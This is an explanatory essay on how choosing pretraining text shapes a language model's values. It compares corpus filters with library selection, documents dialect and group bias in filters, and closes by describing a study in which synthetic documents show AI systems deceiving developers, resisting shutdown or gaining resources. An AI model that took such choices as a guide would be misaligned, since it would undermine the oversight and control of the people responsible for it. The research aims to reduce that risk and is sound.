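# Choosing pretraining text to shape a language model's values

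## How text becomes a model, and why choosing it resembles editing

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the opening of a letter or a recipe, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. A model gets its abilities from its corpus, which is all the text it learns from. Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that held around 250 billion pages in late 2023, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). Developers discard much of this raw text. They decide, mostly with software, which pages to keep, how often each one appears in training, and what other text to include. These decisions affect the model's knowledge. They also affect its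 values and behaviour, though researchers disagree about how much of that influence lasts.

### From text to assistant

A model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it takes a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training algorithm then calculates a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this across the corpus.

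*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports how much data was used to train several fairly small models from scratch. Pretraining began with 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining, a late part of pretraining that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, added another 50 billion, or roughly the last tenth. This produced a base model, which has no settled role and will continue a sermon or a flame war equally well. Post-training then turned it into an assistant, first with 2.15 million example conversations and then with 270,000 pairs of answers, one better than the other. The conversations came to about 4 billion tokens of training, under 1 percent of the amount used before post-training. Commercial developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score rewards the better attempts.

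Learning to predict tokens can teach a model about attitudes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts with the simpler case of arithmetic, where a model needs some grasp of multiplication to predict the rest of a worked multiplication. Similarly, to predict the next post in a forum quarrel, a model needs some representation of what the participants want, how they write and what they will resent. The paper shows a base model continuing a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the continuation, David wants the job himself and writes a lukewarm reference. Producing a plausible ending like this requires a sense of how ambition and friendship influence people.

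The penalty does not distinguish facts from attitudes. Anything that helps predict the next token lowers it, whether that is the boiling point of water or one group of writers' contempt for another. If most writers on a subject share an attitude, that attitude becomes the most likely continuation unless the context suggests otherwise. Marks and his co-authors, who work at the AI company Anthropic, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They call this a useful mental model but are unsure how complete it is. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports an observational result that fits this proposal, an average correlation of 0.88 between political stances in training documents and the stances of models. Establishing the cause requires experiments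 that vary only the text.

### The training loss and what an editor can change in it

A corpus usually comes from several sources, and a short formula describes what training on all of them does:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_i}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

- $L$ is the training loss, the number that training pushes down, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.
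- $D_i$ is source number $i$ out of $n$: an encyclopedia, say, or a forum, or all web pages in Arabic.
- $x$ is a document drawn at random from that source, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many such draws.
- $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole document. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it, so $-\log p_\theta(x)$ is simply the sum of the token penalties described above.
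- $w_i$ is the weight of the source, the share of draws that come from it. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1.

*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in the same way. The weights are ordinary configuration settings, and some developers publish them. *NeoMME* (2026), which describes a model for searching and comparing documents, lists weights for 58 text datasets. Within one collection of text from PDF files, English has a weight of 0.0729, French 0.0146 and Arabic 0.0073. A draw is therefore about ten times as likely to pick an English PDF as an Arabic one.

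With enough capacity and data, the model that minimises $L$ is the one whose probabilities match the weighted mixture of the sources. Suppose two sources both contain stories about a computer whose owners want to switch it off, and the stories all open alike. The computer agrees in 80 percent of the stories in source A and 20 percent of those in source B. With weights of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, the best prediction for a new story is that the computer agrees with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Swapping the weights raises this to 0.62 without changing any story. The weights matter less when the opening reveals its source, through a byline or a turn of phrase, because the model can then continue in the manner of that source alone. Real models only approximate this ideal, and post-training changes the probabilities again.

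The formula leaves an editor four things to do.

The editor can filter out a source by setting its weight to zero. A "source" can be any definable slice of the text, such as one website or every page that a classifier (a program that sorts documents into classes) labels as abusive. Since the weights must add up to 1, removing one slice increases the share of all the others. Tice and colleagues used a list of blocked terms to remove discussion of AI, which cut 9.3 percent of the pretraining text. They filled the gap by drawing again from what remained, so their model read about 453.5 billion distinct tokens plus enough repeats to reach 500 billion.

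Developers routinely raise the weight of some texts, which is called upsampling. *Olmo 3* (2025) included several copies of the documents in the top 5 percent for quality and single copies of the rest. Weights can also change during training. *Marco-MoE* (2026) divided 5.1 trillion tokens into four stages, first raising the share of reasoning text and lowering that of English web pages, then cutting both to make room for nine more languages. *Gaperon* (2025) used 70 to 80 percent web text in its early phases and concentrated its best material in the final 100 billion tokens.

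Developers can also create a new source of text. Tice and colleagues had other language models write millions of documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, then added them to the training text, where they made up about 1 percent of the tokens.

Finally, the editor can change the documents inside a source without changing any weights. Much of this is routine cleanup, such as stripping formatting code from web pages. Clarke (2024), in *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, proposed a more ambitious method in which an existing model would score each document for a trait such as deceptiveness. The developer would then drop the worst documents and have the model rewrite the middling ones. Clarke had not trained a model to test the idea. *Safety Pretraining* describes a framework that combines several of the operations. It uses a classifier to identify unsafe pages, rewrites unsafe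 material to place it in a safer context, and adds new text that teaches refusal.

An anthology editor makes the same choices, leaving pieces out, giving some authors more pages, commissioning new work and revising what comes in. Libraries and archives face these choices at greater scale and write down their rules. The comparison is limited because an anthology's readers can tell from the table of contents who is missing, while a model's users see only its answers.

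### What "model values" means and how researchers measure it

Model values are stable tendencies in what a model prefers, endorses and does. Researchers infer them from its choices and answers, and the term implies nothing about inner experience. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define values similarly, as a stable preference structure that shows in a model's judgments across many contexts. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. Individual answers varied, sometimes even when the question was the same, but they varied around a centre, which must exist for the word "values" to refer to anything.

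The most common test presents a dilemma and makes the model choose between given options. In one of the 4,174 scenarios that Tice and colleagues used, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developer's specification or to the model's own objectives. They asked each question in eight formats, covering both orders of the options, and averaged the results. Base models do not reliably answer questions, so researchers often compare the probabilities a model gives to possible answers instead of reading its replies. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), a study of reasoning about animal welfare, scores a base model by the relative probability it gives to two prewritten completions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measures choices between two actions in a similar way and shuffles their order.

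Shuffling the options matters because their order can change a model's choices. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 model configurations and found this effect in all 18 that met its data requirements. The order shifted choices toward the first option in some and away from it in others. Forced choice also hides indifference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing abstract values. The models gave one of those answers in at least 48 percent of cases, and some did so every time. A preference that looks clear in a two-option test may be slight, or an artefact of the format.

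Researchers use stance questions to ask a model directly whether it agrees with a policy or a moral claim. These questions are easy to ask, and the answers can be compared with surveys of people. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) cites several studies in which the results changed with the language of the prompt, the response format and the order of the questions. A model's choices can also differ from the values it endorses. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare 16 values in the abstract. Both models ranked privacy 14th, but it came first when they had to choose in concrete dilemmas.

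To get that second list, Chiu and colleagues ranked values using 3,000 dilemmas. Another language model labelled each action with the values behind it, and every choice counted as a win for one side, much as chess ratings count games. Human annotators checked the labels for 150 dilemmas and mostly agreed. The ranking is compact and easy to compare across models, but it depends on these labels, and it orders the values from 1 to 16 even where a model has hardly any preference. When Mahajan and colleagues let models decline to choose in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, the agreement between the two rankings fell to about zero or below for many models.

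Chetvergov and colleagues used several instruments to test models on the same situations. By their criteria, a model's ratings of single answers predicted its later choices in 10 of the 17 configurations with usable data, and the link between ratings and freely written answers was weaker. They concluded that the evidence does not support assigning each model a single value profile. A claim that changing a corpus "changed the model's values" is therefore only as reliable as the instrument used to measure them, and is more believable when two different instruments agree.

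### The question, and the case for leaving pretraining broad

Developers already choose text, mostly to improve performance. Chen and colleagues describe the usual goal as finding the mixture weights that give the lowest loss on a held-out test set. That goal does not include values, though they warn that mixtures relying on narrow or biased sources may make later safety work harder. Albalak and colleagues list reducing bias and toxicity among the aims of data selection, and add that the know-how is concentrated in a few organisations, many of which do not publish it. A developer who doubles the weight of a source because test scores improve also changes what the model will say about, for example, a computer whose owners want to switch it off. The question is whether developers should make such choices openly and with values in mind, and what rules they should follow.

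Much alignment research focuses instead on post-training. According to Tice and colleagues, this focus assumes that pretraining produces a fairly neutral base that later stages shape. On this view, developers should keep pretraining broad and set values afterwards, and there are good reasons to hold it.

A developer whose principles change can repeat post-training, but changing the pretraining text means training a new base model, which costs more. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, for models far smaller than commercial ones. Pretraining text is also harder to check, because people can read a few thousand training examples but not a trillion tokens. Filtering out harmful text can also have drawbacks. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) notes evidence that a model trained without such text may understand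 harm less well and comply with harmful requests more readily. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that toxicity was easier to remove from small models trained on some toxic text.

The argument with the most recent evidence behind it is that post-training overrides what a model learned earlier. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave a model 190 million tokens of midtraining text about a charter of fair-trade rules for a fictional shipping world. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same decision. In tests where the two led to different decisions, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit instead, that figure dropped to 13 percent. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value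 Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) were able to bring models with a strong partisan lean back to an even balance by training them further on example answers, though other post-training methods left more of the lean in place. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) studied sycophancy, the habit of giving way to a user's stated opinion, in 29 lines of models. It found that the pattern of questions on which a model gives way forms almost entirely after pretraining.

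But *Alignment Pretraining* reports that differences between its base models shrank without disappearing after identical post-training, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which behaviour learned in pretraining was harder to remove than behaviour learned later. The shipping experiment supports both sides. As long as the fine-tuning examples left the motive open, the model did what it had learned from the earlier text, and a twin trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92 percent of the time. The influence of pretraining text therefore depends heavily on how many situations post-training leaves open, and that number is probably large for an assistant with millions of users.

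A "broad" corpus is also less neutral than it sounds. Chen and colleagues describe two common defaults, weighting every source equally and weighting sources by size. Both are simple and look impartial, but they produce different corpora. Someone who holds the rival view can accept this and still argue that post-training is the better place to correct the result. That argument may become stronger, because developers keep extending post-training, and Anthropic doubts whether models will still resemble characters from their pretraining text after longer and more intensive post-training.

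## Selection policies in libraries and in data filters

A developer who keeps pretraining text broad still has to decide which web pages to include. Libraries and archives faced this kind of decision long before AI developers did, and they usually start by writing down what the collection is for.

### How a library or archive selects

The Hoover Archives in Stanford, California, collect documents on the wars and revolutions of the twentieth century. Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, interviewed archivists there and described how they choose material. A committee agrees on a mission statement, which names the subjects the archive documents. Based on this, it writes a collection policy specifying what the archive accepts, what it refuses and where staff should look for material. Professional curators then appraise each offered collection by asking whether it fits the mission,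 how rare it is, whether its origin is authentic and what value it may have for later generations. Finally, staff go through the accepted material by folder or by document, index it, and discard anything irrelevant or too private. For example, they might keep a diplomat's letters because no other copy exists, but remove a few pages that describe a living person's illness. Archivists record these decisions for the people who will use the collection later.

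A public library mostly buys published books, so price, reviews and local demand matter when it chooses them. The sample policy in the American Library Association's *Selection Criteria* includes these among nine general criteria. It then lists seventeen criteria about content, such as authority, clarity and the representation of diverse points of view. A book does not have to meet all of the criteria. The association recommends that a library's governing board approve the policy and that the library circulate it widely.

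Libraries also withdraw books that are inaccurate, outdated, worn out or unread, which librarians call weeding. The association's guidance on *Collection Maintenance and Weeding* warns against using weeding to remove controversial titles. It also recommends that a trained librarian review the collection even where software reports on borrowing, because a rarely borrowed book may be the only copy in a group of libraries that lend to one another.

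Jo and Gebru place collection methods on a scale from laissez-faire to interventionist. Crawling the web for whatever is available is at the laissez-faire end, and a curated archive such as Hoover is at the interventionist end. Community archives, where the people documented choose and describe the material, fall in between. No position is best for every purpose, but Jo and Gebru argue that collecting without intervention reproduces existing inequalities in who gets to publish and whose records survive.

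Jo and Gebru's main example is WebText, the dataset of pages linked on the discussion site Reddit that OpenAI built for its early language model GPT-2. A page qualified if the Reddit post had at least three more upvotes than downvotes. According to a 2013 survey, American Reddit users were more likely to be male, young and urban, so their interests decided which pages were included. Jo and Gebru drafted a mission statement for WebText that would have made this method clear to readers. They also sketched a second dataset for Americans who write little online, to be gathered from community archives, oral histories and interviews. They concede that such work is slow and expensive and gives archivists a good deal of power, but they argue that several layers of reviewers spread that power more widely than a single engineer compiling a dataset does.

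### Selection and censorship

Selecting some books means rejecting others, and a writer whose book is rejected may see little difference between a librarian and a censor. The American librarian Lester Asheim tried to define the difference in *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953). More than fifty years later, Pinnell-Stevens, in *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*, called the essay the definitive statement on the question.

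Asheim started with a reader who cannot find James Joyce's *Ulysses* at the library. The reader goes without the book whether customs officers banned it, a pressure group forced it off the shelves, or the librarian decided against buying it. Asheim considered whether the librarian's decision differs from censorship because it affects only one institution. He rejected this idea because in many towns the library was the only real source of books. It would also count a small library as a censor for lacking a scholarly volume it cannot afford, while excusing a large one that refuses a book of minority political opinion.

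He distinguished selectors from censors by how they approach a book. A selector looks for reasons to keep it and considers the whole work, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it, which leads to judging it by isolated words or passages, or by the author's nationality, politics or religion. The selector trusts readers to make up their own minds, but the censor wants to protect them from what they might read.

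Asheim admitted that librarians and censors may apply the same standards. Both consider an author's sincerity, the quality of the writing, the likely effect on readers and the customs of the community. All four are subjective, and people tend to find a book sincere and well written when they agree with it. His test is hard for an outsider to apply, because two people can refuse the same book on the same stated grounds and differ only in how they reached the decision.

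In its *Library Bill of Rights* (1939, last amended in 2019), the American Library Association says libraries should not exclude material because of the origin, background or views of its creators, and should present all points of view on current and historical issues. It also rules out removing material because of "partisan or doctrinal disapproval".

Critics reply that selection still depends on librarians' tastes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that campaigns on the issue, quotes the librarian Will Manley: "We do censor books, and when we censor books, we use the term selection". There is also some research evidence for this. *Potential Collection Development Bias* (Harmeyer, 1995) describes the sociologist Marjorie Fiske's 1950s interviews with 204 school and public librarians and administrators in California. Almost two-thirds of those who chose books said that a controversial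 subject or author could lead them not to buy a book. Among the librarians who firmly supported the freedom to read, 40 percent still took controversy into account in some circumstances, especially if they could find a more respectable reason for avoiding the book.

Harmeyer then looked at what libraries owned. Ten judges, half from each side of the abortion debate, rated eight books on a scale from strongly pro-life to strongly pro-choice, and Harmeyer counted the copies listed in a catalogue shared by 460 Californian libraries. The libraries were about three times as likely to hold the pro-choice books. Eight books are a small sample for judging bias, and the number of reviews each had received ranged from zero to twelve. Harmeyer cites research showing that libraries buy more of the books that get more reviews, so some of the imbalance may have started with reviewers.

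*Politics and Children's Books* (Slungaard Mumma, 2024), a larger study of 6,631 American public school libraries, found that those in conservative areas had fewer titles about LGBTQ people, racism or abortion, and more Christian fiction. Most libraries still held some controversial books. Pressure probably explains part of the difference, since 37 percent of librarians in a 2023 School Library Journal survey said book challenges had influenced what they bought.

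Written principles give critics a standard for judging selection, even though they clearly do not remove taste from it. Harmeyer could call the imbalance a failing because the profession had publicly committed to presenting all points of view.

### A web-text pipeline, read as a policy

Few pretraining datasets come with such a commitment. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) treats these datasets as informal archives and their filters as a form of appraisal. Most developers publish relatively little about how or why they chose their text. But the software has to apply some rule, so anyone who can read the pipeline's code can work out much of the policy. The steps below are typical, though their order varies.

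A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, determines what is available to choose from. It cannot save spoken conversation or paper records that no one has put online, so it excludes a large amount of language before any filter runs.

A language detector then estimates each page's language. A pipeline for an English model drops pages that score too low for English. These can include pages written in English that differs from the detector's training text.

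Simple rules remove pages that do not look like prose. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) prepared web text for an audit using a common pair of rules, which drop documents with fewer than five sentences or an average of fewer than ten words per sentence. These rules remove menus and error messages with little computation, but they would also remove a haiku or a play whose characters speak in short lines.

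A quality classifier gives each remaining page a score $q(x)$, and the pipeline keeps page $x$ only if $q(x) > \tau$, where the developer sets the threshold $\tau$. One older design scores pages by their resemblance to text that researchers already consider good, often Wikipedia. A popular newer one scores educational value from 0 to 5. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes the training of a small model, uses such a classifier, FineWeb-Edu, to select web pages, and makes the selection policy stricter by raising $\tau$ from 2.75 in the first stage of training to 3.2 in the second.

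A toxicity filter removes pages that contain listed words or that a classifier rates as abusive. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages. Its developers did not apply them to code, mathematics or two collections of web pages that had scored highly for educational value, because they considered those already filtered.

Deduplication removes repeated text, which protects privacy to some extent because a model is more likely to reproduce a passage it saw many times. It also discards information about popularity. A library buys ten copies of a novel when many readers want it, but a deduplicated corpus holds one copy each of a much-copied speech and an obscure product page. Some developers, including Olmo 3's, later put some copies back, but they choose them by quality score rather than popularity.

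A library might write the resulting policy this way: "We collect public web pages in recognisable English, made of full sentences, that resemble teaching material and contain no word on our list. We take one copy of each." A governing board would probably ask why teaching material should come first and who wrote the list.

Desai and colleagues compared four well-known datasets, and the differences show how much room there is for choice.

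| | WebText | The Pile | ROOTS | Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | OpenAI | A volunteer effort that became the non-profit EleutherAI | BigScience, over 1,000 researchers from 60 countries | Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit |
| Languages | English | English | 59 | English |
| Test of quality | A link from Reddit with at least 3 points | An off-the-shelf cleaning tool for web pages; other sources unfiltered | Rules against repetition, search-engine spam and page code | Rules, some taken from earlier datasets |
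| Toxic language | Block list | Mostly described, seldom removed | Removal of pages with a high ratio of flagged terms in their language | Classifiers and rules, set for each source |
| Personal details | No public account | No specific measures; all data already public | Removal of email addresses, social media handles and IP addresses | Removal of email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses; people can ask for removal |
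| Public record | List of the most frequent websites | Account of each source and code for some | Account of many decisions and a search tool | Account of many decisions and code to repeat them |

The two later datasets, ROOTS and Dolma, are more fully documented. With a search tool like the one for ROOTS, an outsider can look for a name or a dialect without trusting the developer's description, much as a researcher uses a finding aid in an archive.

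Gao and colleagues, who created the Pile, deserve credit for giving reasons for their selections early on. In 2020, they published their position on copyright and explained why they had left out certain sources. They excluded the Congressional Record, the official account of debates in the United States Congress, because it contained so much racist material. They also excluded a large erotic fiction site, which they had already downloaded, because they objected to its stereotypes and worried that, as their only source of short stories, it would skew what a model learned about fiction.

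By Asheim's standard, the decision about Congress looks doubtful. It rejects two centuries of debate because of some of the speeches, and a historian may well want a model that knows how segregationists argued. The second decision is closer to a librarian's reasoning, since it considers how one source would fit with the rest of the collection. Readers can argue about both decisions because Gao and colleagues gave their reasons, whereas the only reason available for a page removed by a toxicity filter is its score.

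### Who the filters drop

The best-known case is C4, a cleaned copy of the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Its creators removed every page that contained any word on a list of "bad words". Desai and colleagues cite a 2021 investigation which found that this filter was poor at removing harmful language and disproportionately removed pages that mention sexual minorities and pages in African American and Hispanic-aligned English.

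In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to count documents in African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, in versions of C4 filtered with and without the list. The version without the list has 395 million documents, of which the classifier identified 447,032 as African American Language. Filtering with the list reduced these counts to 365 million and 280,604, removing about 8 percent of all documents and 37 percent of those classified as African American Language.

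Some of the 37 percent is probably junk. Three annotators who speak the variety checked samples of what the classifier had found, and identified features of the variety in under half of them. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of rappers. The annotators also found fewer stereotyped or inappropriate texts in the filtered version, so the list served part of its purpose. But filtering with it meant rejecting texts over a single word without considering the rest, which is the habit Asheim attributed to censors.

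Quality classifiers can exclude some groups' writing even without a blocklist. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the kind of filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which favors text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages shared on Reddit, and ran it on American high school newspapers. The filter selected against writing from "poorer, less educated, rural areas". The writers were of similar age and worked in the same genre, so age and genre are less likely to explain the difference in scores.

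In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million passages in which website owners describe themselves, extracted their occupations, interests and locations, and applied ten quality and language filters. Some of the quality classifiers worked much like topic filters, selecting some subjects over others. Language detectors missed English pages from some parts of the world.

Developers have since partly replaced the filters in these studies, but tests of newer ones show similar problems. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen gave the African American Language texts lower scores on average. Those texts were also shorter, which may explain some of the gap if a filter favours long documents. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, so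 a preference for text that resembles Wikipedia does not by itself explain the lower scores.

The educational classifier has a stronger effect. Deas and colleagues classified about 0.03 percent of documents in FineWeb, a large web dataset, as African American Language. In FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that passes the educational filter, the share was roughly thirty times smaller, at 0.0009 percent, or 15,907 documents out of 1.8 billion. They used the same imperfect classifier to identify the dialect in both datasets, so the comparison is more reliable than either figure alone. The educational filter is meant to favour textbooks over conversation. That is a selection policy, and it leaves a model with almost no text from which to learn African American Language.

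Changing the filters would only partly help, because few transcripts of natural speech are online. Eleven of the 16 filters already favored such transcripts over song lyrics and social media posts. About 12 percent of the C4 documents classified as African American Language overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. The crawl may therefore matter more than any later step.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared a range of harm filters and found that both word lists and classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. In 2026, Stranisci and colleagues applied four filters, including the word list used for C4, to 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl. They then took the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged and compared how often each filter flagged different groups. Among these sentences, the C4 list had flagged 77 percent of those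 about transgender people and 49 percent of those about cisgender people (whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth). It had flagged 61 percent of the sentences about women and 47 percent of those about men. It had also flagged 99 percent of the sentences about Central Americans, while the classifier used for Dolma flagged only 8 percent of the same sentences. The 99 percent figure may come from a single kind of page, such as adult advertising.

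That comparison included only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the percentages do not measure how much of all writing about a group is removed. They do show that the results depend heavily on the choice of filter. For transgender people, a list of racial and misogynist slurs showed a slight difference in the opposite direction because it lacked the relevant vocabulary.

Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences, and would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence explaining how to examine a wart by scraping off a little skin. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the true error rate is probably lower, but it would have to be much lower for the filters to be considered precise.

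Small differences between groups also compound when text passes through several filters. Suppose four filters in a row each keep 90 percent of one group's pages and 80 percent of another's. If the filters err independently, 66 percent of the first group's pages survive and 41 percent of the second's, a gap of 25 points, though an audit of any single filter would find a gap of only ten.

### Turning a written rule into a classifier

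A developer who wanted to select as a good library does could begin with a sentence that a board might approve:

> The corpus leaves out pages whose main purpose is to demean people for belonging to a group. It keeps pages that report, quote, study or remember such abuse.

Software cannot apply this directly, but a language model can follow an instruction based on it:

> Read the whole page before you score it. Give 0 if nothing in it demeans people for belonging to a group. Give 1 if such passages appear only in quotation, testimony, fiction or study. Give 2 if the page demeans people in its own voice but has a different main purpose. Give 3 if demeaning them is its main purpose. Copy out the passage that decided the score. If you hesitate between two scores, choose the lower.

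The pipeline would remove pages that score 3 and send a sample of those that score 2 to human reviewers. Reading the whole page and choosing the lower score when in doubt are attempts to follow Asheim's preference for keeping material. The copied passage lets a reviewer see quickly what went wrong. A word list allows none of this, and it cannot distinguish a slur in a racist pamphlet from the same slur in the memoir of someone it was used against.

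Using a large model to score every page would be expensive, so developers usually have it score a sample and then train a much smaller classifier to predict those scores. The classifier can miss many of the distinctions made in the instruction. If most of the pages that scored 3 contain slurs, for example, it may learn only to look for slurs, as a word list would. Developers should test it on memoirs, court judgments, song lyrics and dialect before using it.

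Two recent projects had trouble measuring text quality. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that models rated overall quality inconsistently because the concept is ambiguous, so its developers switched to narrower questions about educational, scientific and offensive content. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes two Arabic quality classifiers that scored high accuracy on one test set but correctly identified none of the good documents. Accuracy alone can hide this failure when nearly every document in a test set is poor, because a classifier that rejects everything is then almost always right.

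Even a good classifier makes many mistakes at scale. If it handles 500 million documents and wrongly excludes 1 percent of them, the corpus loses 5 million documents that the written policy says it should keep. A reviewer who checks one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 42 years to read them. Finding them would take longer, because no one knows in advance which exclusions are mistakes. If the classifier rejects 50 million documents in all, the reviewer would need more than 400 years to read every rejection.

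A developer can still measure the error rate. Of the 50 million rejections in this example, 5 million, or 10 percent, are wrong. To estimate a proportion $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95 percent confidence, reviewers need a random sample of about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.01^2} \approx 3{,}460$$

documents. One person could read these in about 58 hours. Separate samples for twenty dialects or communities would take around seven months. That is a modest expense for a company that trains large models, and it would bring to light the kind of imbalance that outside researchers have had to discover for themselves.

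But the reviewers would need to agree on what counts as a mistake. The two students who worked with Stranisci and colleagues made the same decision about 85 percent of the time. When reviewers disagree on 15 percent of cases, a measured error rate of 10 percent depends heavily on who the reviewers are. Archives deal with this by having committees set the general rules and trained staff make individual decisions. Desai and colleagues suggest that developers involve the affected communities when writing the criteria, which would settle at least some disagreements before scoring starts.

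### A reader's choice and a model's single voice

The comparison with libraries fits how people select text better than it fits what happens to the text afterwards. A written purpose, a policy that outsiders can read and a second reviewer are useful both for choosing library books and for choosing training data.

Library readers choose among books and can see who wrote them. Someone who borrows a polemic knows it is one person's view and can also borrow a reply to it. A library can therefore hold a book without endorsing it, and the association's sample policy states that selection does not imply endorsement. A language model's user usually gets a single answer that draws on many documents and has no named author.

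The number of copies therefore matters in a corpus in a way that it does not on a library shelf. If a library has 99 books in favour of a policy and one against, a reader who wants the opposing case can find it and read it in full. If an idealised model trained on those hundred books continued a neutral opening on the subject, it would argue against the policy about one time in a hundred. Including a minority view satisfies the Library Bill of Rights, but in a corpus it may make almost no difference to what most users see.

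Users can get some of the choice back by asking for the opposing argument, or for an answer from a particular school of thought. A model can only do this well if its corpus included that school's writing, which is a good reason to collect widely. But users have to know the other view exists before they can ask for it, whereas a person browsing a shelf can come across it by accident.

Asheim's argument for keeping shocking books is also weaker when applied to pretraining, because it relied on a "rational intelligent adult" who reads the book and judges it. In pretraining, no such reader judges the text before it affects the model, although the model may learn from the text around an abusive passage how other people regard it. The case for leaving something out is therefore stronger for a corpus than for a library, provided that removing it improves the model's behaviour, which takes experiments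 to establish.

A dataset builder's decision can also affect more collections than a librarian's. Asheim pointed out that a librarian controls only one collection, though he thought this was not enough to clear librarians of censorship. Dataset builders copy one another. OpenAI never released WebText, but others imitated it as OpenWebText, which went into The Pile and from there into many more models. The educational classifier has spread in the same way. IMU-1's developers applied it to web pages and synthetic textbooks, and Apertus's developers used two collections that had been filtered with it. The school libraries that Slungaard Mumma studied differed from one another, so a book missing from one district could be on the shelf in the next, but a page that the educational classifier scores near zero is missing from every collection built with it.

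## Removing text and adding text: the measured effects

A developer who leaves a kind of text out of pretraining usually expects the model to behave better without it. Controlled tests of this expectation are expensive and rare. Tice and colleagues ran one on text about AI and describe it as the first of its kind.

Web text includes a lot of writing in which AI systems behave badly, from stories such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* to technical papers on how a model might deceive its developers. A model trained to predict this writing also learns to associate AI with such behavior, and may behave that way itself when a developer later tells it that it is an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of the people responsible for the system, for instance by lying to them or resisting shutdown. If the idea is right, publishing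 warnings about AI slightly increases the danger, and developers can reduce it by changing the text they train models on.

### Four models and what they read

Tice and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each and gave them all the same post-training. They trained the first on unfiltered text and the second on text with writing about AI filtered out. They trained the other two on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which are training texts generated by language models. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

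The filter, a list of blocked terms, removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining text and 7.9 percent of the midtraining text. It removed any page containing certain terms, such as "OpenAI", "Skynet" or "transformer", the design behind most language models. It also removed pages that combined a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with a hostile or ominous word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents by hand to test the list. They wanted it to catch all 230 that showed machines or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while removing less than a tenth of the corpus.

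Much of what the filter caught was harmless. It flagged a news report on a public hearing about military ethics, and part of a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on networking. It probably also caught pages about electrical transformers. Tice and colleagues accepted such losses because they wanted almost nothing about AI to get through, and they say the method would not suit a commercial model.

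Language models wrote the synthetic documents from scenarios in the test itself. They used the 2,671 of its 4,174 two-choice scenarios that were based on articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each one, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI facing a similar situation chooses well, and about as many in which it chooses badly. The documents took forms such as news stories, lecture transcripts and film synopses. In many of the documents where the AI chooses well, it considers the bad option first. Each of the two models was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of its documents, or 1 percent of its training text.

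The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to new situations. In every scenario, the misaligned action is tempting because it would serve almost any goal, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The researchers checked the questions by putting them to GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. It chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time when told to be harmless, and 99 percent when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

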